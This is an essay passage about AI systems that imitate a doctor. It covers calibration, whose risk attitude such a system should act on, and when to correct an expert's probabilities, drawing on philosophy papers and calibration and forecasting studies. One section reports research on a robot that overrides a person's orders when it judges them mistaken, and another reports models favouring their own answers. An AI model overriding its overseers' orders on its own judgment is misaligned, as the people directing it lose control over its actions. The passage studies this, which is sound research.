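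Some training methods may also make the student more confident than the teacher. According to the theory in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025), a student is more likely to outperform its teacher when the student's predictions have lower entropy, meaning they put more probability on fewer answers. The paper also recommends combining the usual loss with a reversed version that is less sensitive to the teacher's uncertainty. Greater confidence may help a student that has correctly rejected its teacher's mistakes. But if a student of the pneumonia doctor raised its estimate from 90% to 99% for the 200 patients, its calibration would get worse.

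Researchers have paid less attention to calibration than to accuracy. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyses theoretically how weak-to-strong training affects the strong model's calibration, and describes the subject as understudied.

The AI in the blood-cell study inherited a human level of certainty, although it was accurate enough to justify more. This is some direct evidence that confidence can pass from teacher to student separately from accuracy. The AI's training resembled distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's full probabilities instead of only its chosen answers. Training on full probabilities can preserve doubts that the student has less reason to hold, whereas training only on verdicts discards even justified doubts. The hospital therefore cannot assume that its calibration table for the doctor also describes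 her imitator. If the model were trained only on her verdicts, the hospital would need to lower the model's 100% to 60% and raise its 0% to 5%.

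## Whose attitude to risk the system should act on

A doctor can be right about every probability and still want something different from what her patients want. Suppose the hospital's system correctly puts the chance of pneumonia at 5% for each of the 800 lower-risk patients. Whether it gives them antibiotics depends on its action threshold, the probability at which it treats. If it copies the pneumonia doctor's threshold of 4%, all 800 will take the drug because she is cautious, even if some of them would accept the risk of going without it.

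### Two reasons for a low threshold

A doctor may have a low threshold for prescribing because she thinks a missed case is far worse than an unnecessary prescription. She may also give the worst outcome extra weight simply because it is the worst. Decision theorists usually reserve the term "risk attitude" for this extra weight, and the ethical debate is mostly about it.

In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma imagines a patient who values every remaining year of life equally and has to choose between two treatments. The first is certain to shorten her life by 2 years. The second has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise has no effect on its length, an average loss of 1.8 years. Someone who is neutral about risk takes the second. A more cautious person may take the first, to rule out losing 18 years. A growing number of decision theorists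 consider both choices rational.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a formula for such preferences, called risk-weighted expected utility. For an option with two possible outcomes, where q is the probability of the better one, it is:

value = worse outcome + r(q) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

The function r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(q) = q, the formula gives the ordinary average. If r(q) is less than q, the person is cautious. With r(q) = q², for example, the second treatment is worth −18 + 0.9² × 18, or about −3.4 years, which is worse than losing 2 years for certain.

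The same formula can separate the two reasons for a doctor's low threshold. Suppose anyone who takes antibiotics ends up 1 unit below full health, whether or not they have pneumonia, and anyone with untreated pneumonia ends up 10 units below. The benefit of treatment is then 9 times the harm, so a risk-neutral doctor has a threshold of 10%.

Now suppose she cares five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half. According to *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2022), Buchak considers this close to the limit of reasonable caution. This weighting gives r(0.5) = 1/6, and one function that fits is r(q) = q^2.585. The doctor treats when a certain loss of 1 is better than the gamble of not treating, which is worth −10 + 10 × r(1 − p). With this function, the doctor treats whenever p is above 4%.

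So a doctor who treats at 4% may think the benefit is 24 times the harm, or she may think it is 9 times the harm and be about as cautious as Buchak considers reasonable.

### Three views of choosing for someone else

Thoma describes three views about which attitude to apply when choosing for another person. She calls them permissive, required and deferential.

On the permissive view, the decision-maker may apply any rational attitude to risk, including her own. The philosopher Luc Bovens defends a similar view by appealing to the responsibility people feel when they choose for others. A doctor may feel that she cannot let a disaster happen to a patient in her care, and so take fewer risks than the patient would choose for himself. Thoma replies that if the decision-maker may choose the attitude, it is unclear why she may be more cautious than the patient but not more daring.

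Many doctors seem more careful with their patients than with themselves. Nebout, Cavillon and Ventelou (2018), in *Comparing GPs' risk attitudes for their own health and for their patients'*, surveyed 1,568 French general practitioners, who said they were much less willing to take risks with their patients' health than with their own. Mackay, Clark and colleagues, in *Risk taking propensity*, found that surgeons were more inclined to take risks than patients and nurses were. Yet the surgeons favoured a temporary stoma, which protects a newly joined bowel, at a lower risk of leakage than the other two groups did. The researchers suggest this may be because surgeons feel personally responsible for a leak.

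Even if that feeling entitles a surgeon to be cautious, it is a poor reason for an AI to be cautious. An AI trained on her decisions would reproduce her caution in cases she never sees and may not be responsible for.

On the deferential view, the decision-maker should use the affected person's attitude to risk, or her best guess at it after taking reasonable steps to find out. One argument for this view is that people's attitudes to risk help determine which gambles are good for them. Losing 2 years for certain may be better for a cautious patient than a 10% risk of losing 18. Another is that respecting a patient's autonomy means choosing as he would.

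On the required view, the decision-maker must apply one attitude to risk, such as neutrality or a particular degree of caution, whatever she or the affected person prefers. Philosophers defend this view mainly for cases in which nobody knows the affected person's attitude, and some also defend it for decisions that affect many people at once.

How people now choose for others does not settle whose attitude to risk the system should act on. A meta-analysis by Polman and Wu, which Thoma cites, found that people take less risk for others than for themselves in some situations and more risk in different ones. It also found that people's choices for others have little to do with their predictions of what those others would choose. Thoma notes that unless the permissive view is right, people regularly fail in their obligations. That does not establish the permissive view, because people may well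 be failing.

She argues that the answer depends largely on what a risk attitude is. Suppose a doctor gives a cautious patient the riskier treatment, and the patient is lucky and loses no years of life. If he was cautious only because he wanted to live as many years as he could, he has everything he wanted. If he also cared about avoiding the danger itself, the doctor deprived him of something he valued. In that case, the usual reasons for respecting his values also apply to his risk attitude.

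The case for deferring to a person's attitude to risk is weaker if that attitude is only a method of choosing. Thoma compares it to a habit of always picking the left of two equally good lettuces, which someone shopping for you has no reason to copy. Caution may matter more than such a habit, for instance if it is an important part of a person's character. But even a cautious person may be glad to have someone bolder act for them.

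### Caution as the default

A hospital cannot defer to a patient's attitude to risk without knowing it. Under Buchak's "Risk Principle", someone deciding for another person should use that person's own attitude if they know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious reasonable one.

Mogensen recounts an example of Buchak's in which an acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would completely relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would leave mild pain from a pulled muscle and moderate pain from a spasm. Buchak thinks we should choose ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely or we know our acquaintance would gamble on heat. Her reason is that nobody could reasonably complain that we were too careful.

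If the benefit of antibiotics is 9 times the harm, the most cautious reasonable attitude lowers the threshold for treatment to about 4%. A system that followed Buchak's principle would therefore treat all 800 lower-risk patients unless they were known to be less cautious.

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, object that people can reasonably complain about too much caution. A client whose financial planner avoids every risk is less likely to lose money, but also less likely to make large gains. Anyone who assumes that the losses matter much more than the missed gains is already strongly averse to risk. Thoma also discusses Hecht's argument that a gamble can be permissible for someone very badly off if it offers a chance of a minimally decent life.

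Mogensen's objections concern applying the principle to many people, especially future generations. Buchak uses it to argue for very cautious climate policies. Mogensen gives an example in which two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, each have a welfare of 5. A coin flip would give one of them 11 and the other 0. Both have the risk attitude r(q) = q², so each values the flip at 0.5² × 11 = 2.75 and would rather keep the 5.

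Respecting their attitudes means not flipping the coin, even though flipping it is certain to raise their total welfare from 10 to 11. Mogensen shows that a similar conflict arises even for people who do not judge outcomes by total welfare. He concludes that the principle suits a morality concerned with what we can justify to each person, but not one that judges choices only by the value of their outcomes.

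Choices that affect who will exist raise another problem, because the formula gives no value for a person who has no level of welfare in some of the possible outcomes because she doesn't exist in them. Mogensen considers ranking whole populations instead. In one example, this method lowers a prospect's value from 6.67 to 4.55 when a person with a life worth living is added to one of its possible outcomes. He argues that no known way of combining people's interests gives acceptable results in such cases while respecting their risk attitudes.

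The hospital avoids this second problem because its patients already exist. But the conflict in the coin example could arise for any system that chooses for many people.

### Asking the patient

A hospital can often find out what a patient wants. In *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, Makins (2023) argues that doctors should defer to their patients' attitudes to risk. It is widely accepted that doctors should defer to patients about how bad a symptom or side effect would be, and he thinks both of the usual reasons for this also apply to risk.

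One reason is autonomy. A doctor who has to choose for a patient can still respect him by approximating the choice he would make, which depends partly on his attitude to risk. The other is beneficence, the duty to promote the patient's well-being. Some philosophers believe that well-being consists in getting what one prefers, and others that people's preferences are good evidence of what benefits them. Either way, Makins sees no reason to treat preferences about risk differently from preferences about outcomes.

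But some people dislike their own attitudes to risk. Makins describes a patient who always plays safe with his health and wishes he did not, because he misses out on benefits. Another patient habitually takes risks and considers himself foolhardy. Makins thinks it would be a mistake for doctors to imitate either patient, and that they should instead defer to the attitude a patient endorses on reflection, just as it may be better to deny a cigarette to a smoker who craves one but is trying to quit.

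This refinement also helps Makins answer the objection that a risk attitude is only a method of choosing. Even if it is, a patient can have desires about which method others should use on his behalf.

The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published several replies. *Autonomy requires more curiosity and less deference to risk* (2023) favours a "relational" understanding of autonomy. It argues that deferring to risk attitudes could make clinicians less curious about what patients want, and that this is especially worrying in mental healthcare. Other critics point out that doctors cannot easily find out or verify which attitudes a patient endorses, and that a patient may also have views about his reflective views, so there is no obvious place to stop. They add that the refinement could make doctors more paternalistic by narrowing what counts as an autonomous preference. *What about the reasonableness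 of patients' risk attitudes?* (2023) also challenges Makins's opposition to paternalism. Makins defended deference in a response later that year.

The practical objections are serious for a system that tries to infer a patient's deeper wishes from his past behaviour, but less so for one that asks him directly, for example, whether he would take antibiotics if 5 in 100 people like him had pneumonia. He can also say that he would usually refuse but wants to be more careful this time.

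*Ten years on* reports that British court decisions since *Montgomery*, a ruling about which risks doctors must disclose, allow clinicians to take account of a patient's willingness to run risks. For instance, a mother may value a vaginal birth enough to accept the risks to her and her baby.

*Doctors as Appointed Fiduciaries* cites a survey of just over 2,000 American patients with chronic conditions, 69% of whom preferred to leave decisions about their care to their doctor. These patients may have trusted their doctor's knowledge without knowing how cautious she is. Their answers also do not show that they would accept the same decisions from an AI that imitates her.

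### How a faithful copy can wrong a patient

Suppose one of the 800 patients would take antibiotics only if his chance of pneumonia were above 10%. The hospital's system correctly estimates his chance at 5% and has copied the doctor's 4% threshold exactly, so it prescribes the drug. A test of whether the system agrees with the doctor would count this as a success.

On the deferential view, the system has wronged him. Someone else's preference led him to take a drug he would have refused, and nobody asked him about his own. He could make the same complaint about the doctor, but she sees him in person and can notice his reluctance. A system with her threshold built in will apply it to every patient on every night shift unless the hospital makes it ask for the patient's preference.

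The system could also accept too much risk. If a surgeon tolerates more risk than most of her patients would, a system that imitates her will recommend operations that those patients would refuse if they understood the odds.

A patient's attitude should not decide everything, though. Unnecessary antibiotics also make bacteria resistant, which harms other people. A very anxious patient who wants antibiotics for a 1% chance of pneumonia is asking others to bear some of the harm of his caution, and the hospital can reasonably refuse.

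### Representatives and tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues compare two kinds of AI agent. A "proxy agent" represents its user and copies her attitude to risk. An "off-the-shelf tool" produces good results for its user, and its developers set its attitude to risk or limit it to a narrow range.

An assistant that writes emails and arranges meetings in its user's name represents her, so if it takes chances that she never would, it misrepresents her, even when the results are good. For an AI that is a tool rather than a representative, pension portfolios are a model. Savers choose from a short menu that experts have designed, and can compare the results first. In one investment firm's hypothetical figures for 1970 to 2014, a conservative portfolio grew by 8.1% a year and at worst lost 14%, while an aggressive one grew by 10% a year and at worst lost 44%. Developers could publish similar records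 for AI tools, but doing so would be harder for agents they tune to individual users.

The choice between the two models depends partly on whether attitudes to risk matter in themselves. If exposure to danger is bad for a cautious user even when all goes well, she has reason to want a representative. If her caution is only a means to a comfortable retirement, a tool that gets her there by taking more risk may serve her just as well.

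A representative can also copy its user too closely. Someone who is cautious about every investment may put all her savings into government bonds, which makes her more likely to retire with too little. If she is also cautious about her retirement, her two attitudes conflict. As with Makins's reluctant patient, the representative would need to know which attitude she endorses.

Developers have many options between deferring fully to the user's attitude to risk and fixing one for everyone. They can copy the user's attitude within limits, start from a default that adjusts partly to the user, let the user choose from a menu, or make the agent more cautious when the stakes are higher.

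Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that some limits are necessary to protect other people. A self-driving car should not copy an owner who drives 30 miles per hour over the speed limit. Copying a cautious owner can also endanger others, since a car whose owner is terrified of being late may speed to make sure she is on time. Limits that protect only the user are more controversial because they are paternalistic, but Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt it would be responsible to offer a financial agent that puts all of a client's money into lottery tickets.

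On either model, there is no special reason for the hospital's system to act on the pneumonia doctor's attitude to risk, because she is neither the user whom the system represents nor the developer who sets a tool's limits. Her attitude would be the right one for a copy that she used for her own affairs, such as an agent that manages her savings.

### The same choice many times

Caution that seems reasonable in a single case can do a lot of damage when a system repeats it. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), Thoma imagines an automated rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Thoma thinks many people would choose the first, and that this choice is neither irrational nor immoral.

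But if the centre faces 100 such choices, always going to the first accident saves exactly 100 people. Always going to the second saves 150 on average, and the chance of saving fewer than 100 is under 0.5%. In another of her examples, self-driving cars face 100,000 dangerous situations. They kill an average of 300 people in total if they always avoid the worst possible crash, and 200 if they always take the option with the lower average number of deaths.

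An AI acting for the individual who would otherwise have faced the choice should sometimes be as cautious as that person. But if it acts for the designers or regulators who control thousands of such choices, it should be neutral about risk. Thoma calls this dilemma the "moral proxy problem".

The same problem arises with the pneumonia patients. If the benefit of antibiotics is 9 times the harm, leaving the 800 lower-risk patients untreated is better on average, as shown earlier. It would be worse only if more than 80 of them were ill, and the expected number is 40. If the cases are independent, the chance of that is far less than one in a million. A doctor who treats all 800 out of extreme caution about each one will therefore almost certainly produce a worse overall result.

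This argument works only against caution that is a risk attitude in the strict sense. If a missed case is so bad that the benefit of treatment is 24 times the harm, treating all 800 is better on average, and repeating the decision gives the hospital no reason to stop. The hospital therefore needs to know why the doctor's threshold is low. It could ask her how many unnecessary prescriptions would be as bad as one missed case if all of these outcomes were certain.

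The argument also depends on the cases being independent. If a new strain of bacteria makes untreated pneumonia much more dangerous, it does so for all 800 patients at once, and their bad luck does not average out.

Thoma sees problems with both options. If designers follow each individual's caution, they knowingly accept results that are almost certainly worse overall. If they impose risk neutrality, companies or governments take over choices that individuals used to make, and those individuals have to live with decisions they would not have made. She argues that both options also make it hard to share responsibility. It seems unfair to blame designers for the total number of deaths if they followed their users' caution, or to blame users for a gamble that makes sense only across thousands of cases.

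*Taking Risks on Behalf of Others* (Zhou, 2026), a Princeton thesis that discusses AI in medical treatment, proposes deferring to patients whenever their attitudes to risk are known. If their attitudes are unknown and the choice recurs often, Zhou recommends that decision-makers maximise expected utility, which means being neutral about risk.

Deferring to the patient's attitude to risk seems a sensible starting point for the hospital. A patient who prefers to take antibiotics just in case doesn't benefit if 800 refusals would work out well on average, and he bears most of the consequences. But a rescue centre can't defer to everyone when saving some people means leaving others, so the case for risk neutrality is stronger there.

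### Whose attitude governs in each role

Whose attitude to risk a system should act on depends on what people use it for. An adviser leaves the decision to someone else, so it should give the probability and the likely consequences of each option. A patient who reads only "take antibiotics" cannot tell whether he is in danger or the doctor the system imitates is cautious. A simulation of the doctor, such as one used to teach students how she thinks, should keep her attitude to risk, because otherwise it would be inaccurate. If the hospital began treating patients based on the simulation's answers, the simulation would become a tool used on third parties who did not choose it.

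| Role | Example | Whose attitude governs | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal representative | An agent that invests its user's savings | The user's, as she endorses it on reflection, within limits that protect others | The agent acts in her name and she bears most of the consequences |
| Adviser | A system that explains treatment options to a patient | The patient's | He makes the decision and needs the facts without someone else's caution mixed in |
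| Tool used on third parties | The hospital's night-shift system | Each patient's, if known; otherwise a default that the hospital sets openly, close to neutral for independent choices that recur often | The patients bear most of the consequences and did not choose the doctor's attitude |
| Simulation of a person | A model of the doctor for teaching students | The doctor's | Its purpose is to show what she would do, and nobody receives treatment because of it |

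## When to follow the expert's probabilities and when to correct them

Unlike an attitude to risk, a probability can be wrong. When the pneumonia doctor gives 200 patients a 90% chance of pneumonia and only 120 have it, her figure is wrong whatever she or her patients prefer, which is a strong reason to correct it. But she may know things about a patient that aren't in the hospital's records, and whoever corrects her can also be wrong.

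### Reasons to correct her

People who state a probability are normally trying to get it right. If the hospital showed the doctor that only 60% of the patients she gave a 90% chance of pneumonia had it, she would probably want to lower her figure. A system that kept giving 90% would then be repeating a claim she would withdraw. Makins wanted doctors to defer to the attitudes that patients endorse on reflection, and few experts would, on reflection, endorse a probability they knew was wrong.

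She might refuse to withdraw her 90% estimate and object that the hospital's tests miss early cases, so that more than 120 of the 200 patients were ill. For 90% to be right, the tests would have to have missed the illness in 60 of the 80 patients who seemed healthy. The hospital can investigate this disagreement about evidence, and if she is right, it should raise its own figure. Whether she withdraws the estimate or defends it, her having said 90% is not enough reason to give that figure.

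Other people also act on the number. Someone who reads 90% for each of the 200 patients expects 20 of them to have something other than pneumonia, but 80 do. A junior doctor who stops looking for other causes at 90% could overlook heart failure or a blood clot in the lung. If doctors start treatment at 10%, the inflated figure of 20% for the 800 patients leads to needless prescriptions.

However, colleagues who know the doctor may already discount her estimates. If they have learned to read her 90% as about 60%, and the system starts giving the corrected 60% without telling them, they will discount it again. The straight line that describes her errors would turn 60% into about 22%, far below the true rate. The hospital can prevent this by stating whose estimate the number is.

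### Reasons to follow her

The doctor has examined the patient and noticed things the hospital's statistics don't capture. This is a good argument against replacing her judgment but a weaker one against recalibrating it. If her patients' charts all look alike and she tells the patients apart by the sound of their lungs, a system that uses only the charts does worse than she does. A system that corrects her 90% to 60% and her 20% to 5% does better than she does, and it keeps her private information because its output still depends on which figure she wrote.

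The argument also supports following the doctor more strongly than it supports following a model that imitates her. On the night shift, a model that has not heard the patient's lungs has no private information that would justify following it, even if it assigns a probability of 90% as often as she does.

Accountability is another reason for keeping her figure. The doctor can explain why she wrote 90%, and a patient or a court can hold her to it. It may be unclear who answers for a 60% from a table. But if she never saw the patient, she can't answer for a copy's 90% either. The hospital can make someone responsible for approving the table, and can keep her original figures on file so anyone can see what changed.

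Consent matters too. A doctor who agreed to let a hospital imitate her may not have agreed to let it publish altered conclusions under her name. Someone who consults the AI double of Duan Tao, the Shanghai obstetrician, may want Duan's opinion rather than a statistician's revision of it. Both objections are mainly to presenting a corrected estimate as the expert's own. The hospital can instead present the corrected figure as its own estimate, based partly on the doctor's judgments, and ask her permission for that use. Patients also have to consent to treatment, and a patient who hears 90% when the true figure is 60% agrees on the basis of false information.

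The remaining objection is that the correction may be worse than the error. Let q be the doctor's figure, r the true rate and n the number of cases from which the hospital estimates that rate. Copying her produces a squared error of (q − r)². Using the observed rate instead produces an average squared error of r × (1 − r) / n, so correcting is better on average when:

n > r × (1 − r) / (q − r)²

For the pneumonia doctor, three cases in each group would be enough. If another doctor said 70% where the true rate was 60%, it would take 25 cases. If she said 65%, it would take about 100, but reliably detecting a gap that small would take about 380. Correction can therefore help on average before the hospital is sure that the doctor is miscalibrated.

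The formula covers only errors due to chance. It assumes that the hospital tested a fair sample of patients and that the true rate stays the same. If an outbreak multiplied the odds of pneumonia by six and the doctor kept saying 90% for the same kind of patient, she would be right and the hospital's 60% would be too low, so a hospital that corrects her has to keep checking its own figures.

### A robot that does not always obey

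*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines a similar question about orders. It describes a person who gives a robot a series of orders. The robot can carry out each order or do something else. Both are working toward the same goal, but only the person knows what it is, and she sometimes gives the wrong order.

Each action has a list of features, φ, and its value is a weighted sum of them:

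value of action a = θ · φ(a)

The person knows the weights, θ, and the robot has to infer them. If the orders were prescriptions, the features might be the number of ill patients treated and the number of healthy patients treated needlessly, and θ would express how much each one matters. The person tends to order the more valuable action but makes random mistakes:

P(order a) ∝ exp(value of a / β)

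A larger β means more mistakes. If one of her two options is worth 2 units more than the other, she orders the better one 73% of the time when β is 2, and 98% of the time when β is 0.5.

A blindly obedient robot always carries out the latest order. A more autonomous robot estimates θ from all the orders so far and takes the action with the highest estimated value. Milli and colleagues call the second robot's expected gain over the first the "autonomy advantage". They prove that this advantage is never negative if the robot estimates θ as the average of its possible values, weighted by how probable the orders make them.

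Because value is a weighted sum, the action that is best for the average θ also has the highest expected value. The action the person ordered is one of the options, so obeying her cannot have a higher expected value than the robot's choice. The two robots behave identically only if the person never makes a mistake. If she makes more mistakes, the robot can eventually gain more, but it learns more slowly because her orders give it less information.

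The theorem assumes that the robot's model of the person is right. Milli and colleagues used simulations with ten possible actions and ten features to test what happens when the model is wrong. Each simulated robot used the θ that made the person's orders most probable. When the robot's model left out features the person cared about, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. When the model included extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than a blindly obedient one.

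A hospital could easily leave a relevant feature out of its system. Suppose the system accounts only for the benefits and side effects of antibiotics, while the doctor also cares whether a patient lives alone and would struggle to come back if he got worse, so she prescribes antibiotics to some low-risk patients. The system treats those prescriptions as mistakes and withholds the drug from the patients she was most worried about.

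Milli and colleagues found a way for a robot to detect that its list of features is incomplete. Some value of θ nearly always makes a single order the best choice, so a robot using their method should agree with almost any order considered alone. In the simulations, the robot obeyed the first ten orders and checked whether it would have agreed with each one on its own. If it often disagreed, its list was probably incomplete, and it kept obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were. The researchers conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

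### From orders to probabilities

The central argument also applies to probabilities. When the doctor gives a patient a probability q of being ill, the forecast with the lowest expected Brier score is the proportion of patients she rates at q who turn out to be ill. A system that has these proportions will score at least as well on average by reporting them as by repeating q. Missing features are still a danger, because a system that estimates the risk from the chart alone leaves out what the doctor heard.

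But a hospital is in a better position than the robot, because later diagnoses can show that the doctor's 90% was too high. In the model, the person is the final authority on θ, and nothing that happens later can prove her wrong. The model also assumes that her mistakes are random. If she always erred in the same direction, the robot would mistake her error for part of what she wanted. The pneumonia doctor does err this way, but her patients' diagnoses reveal the error.

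An order also differs from a probability because it expresses a decision, which the person may have a right to make even if it is a bad one. A robot that ignores the order takes that decision away from the person. A hospital that prints 60% beside the doctor's 90% leaves her free to decide, so it needs less justification than the robot does. That changes if the hospital's system prescribes by itself or presents the 60% as her opinion.

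### The broken leg

A correction that is right on average can be badly wrong for one patient. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts very accurately whether a certain man will go to the cinema this week. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, because the injury is easy to verify, almost decisive, and rare enough to have been left out of the formula.

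In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, David Faust and Meehl accept that clinicians should depart from a formula in cases like this. But they warn that clinicians who are free to do so find too many exceptions and make more wrong changes than right ones.

The pneumonia doctor example shows why restraint matters. Suppose that for 20 of her 200 high-risk patients she has seen nearly decisive evidence, such as a laboratory result not yet in the chart, and that 19 of the 20 have pneumonia. The hospital's 60% is much too low for them. If the system lets her mark these patients and gives them 95%, while the other 180 stay at 60%, the Brier score for all 1,000 patients improves from 0.086 to about 0.084.

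Now suppose she marks 100 of the 200 because they worry her, and 62 of those 100 have pneumonia. Giving all 100 a 95% probability worsens the score to 0.097, so these careless exceptions do more than four times as much harm to the score as the good ones did good.

The American federal probation system provides evidence on how such exceptions turn out. Its officers use a formula that adds up 15 facts about a person to predict the risk of another arrest. An officer who thinks the result is wrong can change the risk level but has to give a reason and get a supervisor's approval. In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) examined 259,571 cases and found that officers had changed the level in about 11% of them, nearly always upward.

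The changes made the predictions worse. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance, discrimination among the people whose level changed fell from 0.67 with the original levels to 0.56 with the new ones. Much of this decline came from a policy that let officers move people convicted of sex offences to the highest levels. When officers used their own discretion, discrimination fell less, from 0.67 to 0.63.

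The officers' most common reason for a discretionary change was substance abuse, which the formula already includes. Such a change counts the same fact twice, so it is not a broken-leg case. A doctor could make the same mistake by raising the system's estimate because a patient has a fever when the system has already accounted for it.

These results are an imperfect test of the officers' judgment, because people at a higher level get closer supervision, which may itself prevent arrests. Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall arrest rate was 15% under both sets of levels, but it had to be the same because they sorted the same people and the same arrests in two ways. Some of the people whose level officers raised might really have been more dangerous. Still, several earlier studies that Cohen and colleagues review, mostly from Canada, also found that overrides made predictions worse. In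 one study of 11,008 young people in Ohio, the decline was not statistically significant.

Even without a broken leg, it can be unclear which group a patient belongs to. Recht (2025) asks in *The Actuary's Final Word* when prediction is only a matter of careful counting. The hospital's 60% is the rate among all the patients whom the doctor puts at 90%. The rate might be 75% among the smokers and 50% among the rest. Those figures would also be well calibrated, and more useful for an individual patient. The hospital should use the narrower groups if it has enough cases to estimate their rates.

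### Whether a language model is better calibrated than the expert

The hospital's 60% comes from counting diagnoses, so it does not depend on a language model's judgment. If the hospital has no diagnoses to count, it might have a model adjust the doctor's figures using general medical knowledge. That makes sense only if the model is better calibrated than she is.

The eleven models that Michael and colleagues tested were 88% confident and 79% accurate on average, but their miscalibration depended on the difficulty of the question. In one test, the models guessed the age at which a person of a given sex and current age would die, and stated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. Official life tables supplied the true chance. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34% and the true chance was about 10%. When it had to be within 20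 years, their average confidence was 81% and the true chance was 92%. Psychologists have observed the same hard-easy effect in people.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better on this test. Their average confidence was 53.5%, and the true chance was 54.2%. For the other models, the figures were 66.5% and 52.8%. But all these models date from 2025 or earlier, and life tables are unusually tidy compared with the evidence about a patient who has a cough.

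*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. It then replaced the correct answer in each question with the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

| Model | Right answers | Average confidence | Chose "insufficient information" after the removal | Average confidence after the removal |
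|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 19% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 90% | 37% | 87% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 75% | 91% | 16% | 97% |
| Mistral (7B) | 50% | 99% | 24% | almost 100% |

GPT-5 was close to calibrated on the ordinary questions. When the right answer was missing from the options, it still chose a wrong one four times out of five, though with less confidence. Warning the models that clinical details might be incomplete hardly changed their confidence. The missing-answer test is a little unfair, because the question still contained enough information to work out the answer. A model that picked the closest remaining option might still be able to notice when evidence is missing. But the result is worrying for a night-shift system, which will often be given charts that lack something important.

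The way a question is put can also distort a model's probabilities. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models for the chance that something would succeed and, separately, for the chance that it would fail. They measured bias as:

skew = P(success) − (100% − P(failure))

Fourteen models had a positive skew, of 4 to 17 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a negative one. Cho and Koshiyama interpret a positive skew as optimism. But the skew equals P(success) + P(failure) − 100%, so swapping success and failure doesn't change it. A positive skew therefore shows that a model's two answers add up to more than 100%, not that the model favours good outcomes.

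A model with a positive skew might give a patient a 30% chance of having pneumonia and, when someone asks the opposite question, an 80% chance of not having it, for a total of 110%. The skew disappeared when the question stated how common the outcome was, so a hospital that uses a model's own estimates should give it the known rate of pneumonia and ask the question both ways.

A model may also be too confident in its own answer when comparing it with the doctor's. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six models the same answers, sometimes as the model's own and sometimes as the user's. The models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, depending on how the researchers asked. The researchers also found that the training that turns a raw language model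 into an assistant made it more accurate but less well calibrated. A hospital that asks a model to choose between its own estimate and a doctor's should not tell the model which one is its own.

Newer models sometimes give probabilities that are too low. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, without special training, did this with scientific claims. They told true claims from false ones better than chance, but their Brier scores were worse than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. A hospital that assumed such a model was overconfident and lowered its probabilities would make them less accurate.

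### How models compare with expert forecasters

Forecasting allows the most direct comparison between models and skilled people. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly sets teams of AI systems against professional forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question on the platform's scale. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by summer 2026 a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points, which is far too small a gap to distinguish from chance. However, four of the ten professionals did better than every individual AI system.

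In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them on the institute's test, and one ranked above their median forecast on questions from prediction platforms. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Good Judgment has an interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the problem and says its statistical adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The Metaculus comparison does not have this weakness, because the people and the AI systems competed in the same season.

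Earlier claims that models had caught up deserve less trust because many came from testing models on questions that already had answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that information about the outcome can leak into such tests. Opinion has shifted as better evidence arrived. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close, though he works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

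These results make it reasonable to consult a good AI forecaster alongside an economist or a political analyst, and the AI might well correct some of the expert's errors. The results are weaker evidence about medicine. The leading systems search for current information and combine several models, so their track records do not apply to a single model that a hospital has tuned on one doctor. Much of the information that matters in forecasting an election is also public, while a diagnosis can depend on something unpublished, such as the sound of a patient's lungs. Even a model that forecasts as well as the best people can lack that information.

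### Speaking in another person's voice

Developers' published rules affect what an imitation may say. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its own confidence. The constitution's honesty standards apply to sincere statements, so playing a role at the user's request does not count as lying. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asked models to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does.

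By these standards, a model that plays the pneumonia doctor for medical students can say 90%, because the students know they are hearing an imitation. If the same model tells a patient that his chance of pneumonia is 90%, he will take it as a sincere estimate. A disclaimer that the system imitates a certain doctor would not fully prevent this misunderstanding, since most patients would assume her figures are accurate.

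### When to copy, correct or report both

The system should copy the doctor's probability when the user wants to know what she thinks, as in a simulation for students or when a colleague who knows her habits asks for her opinion.

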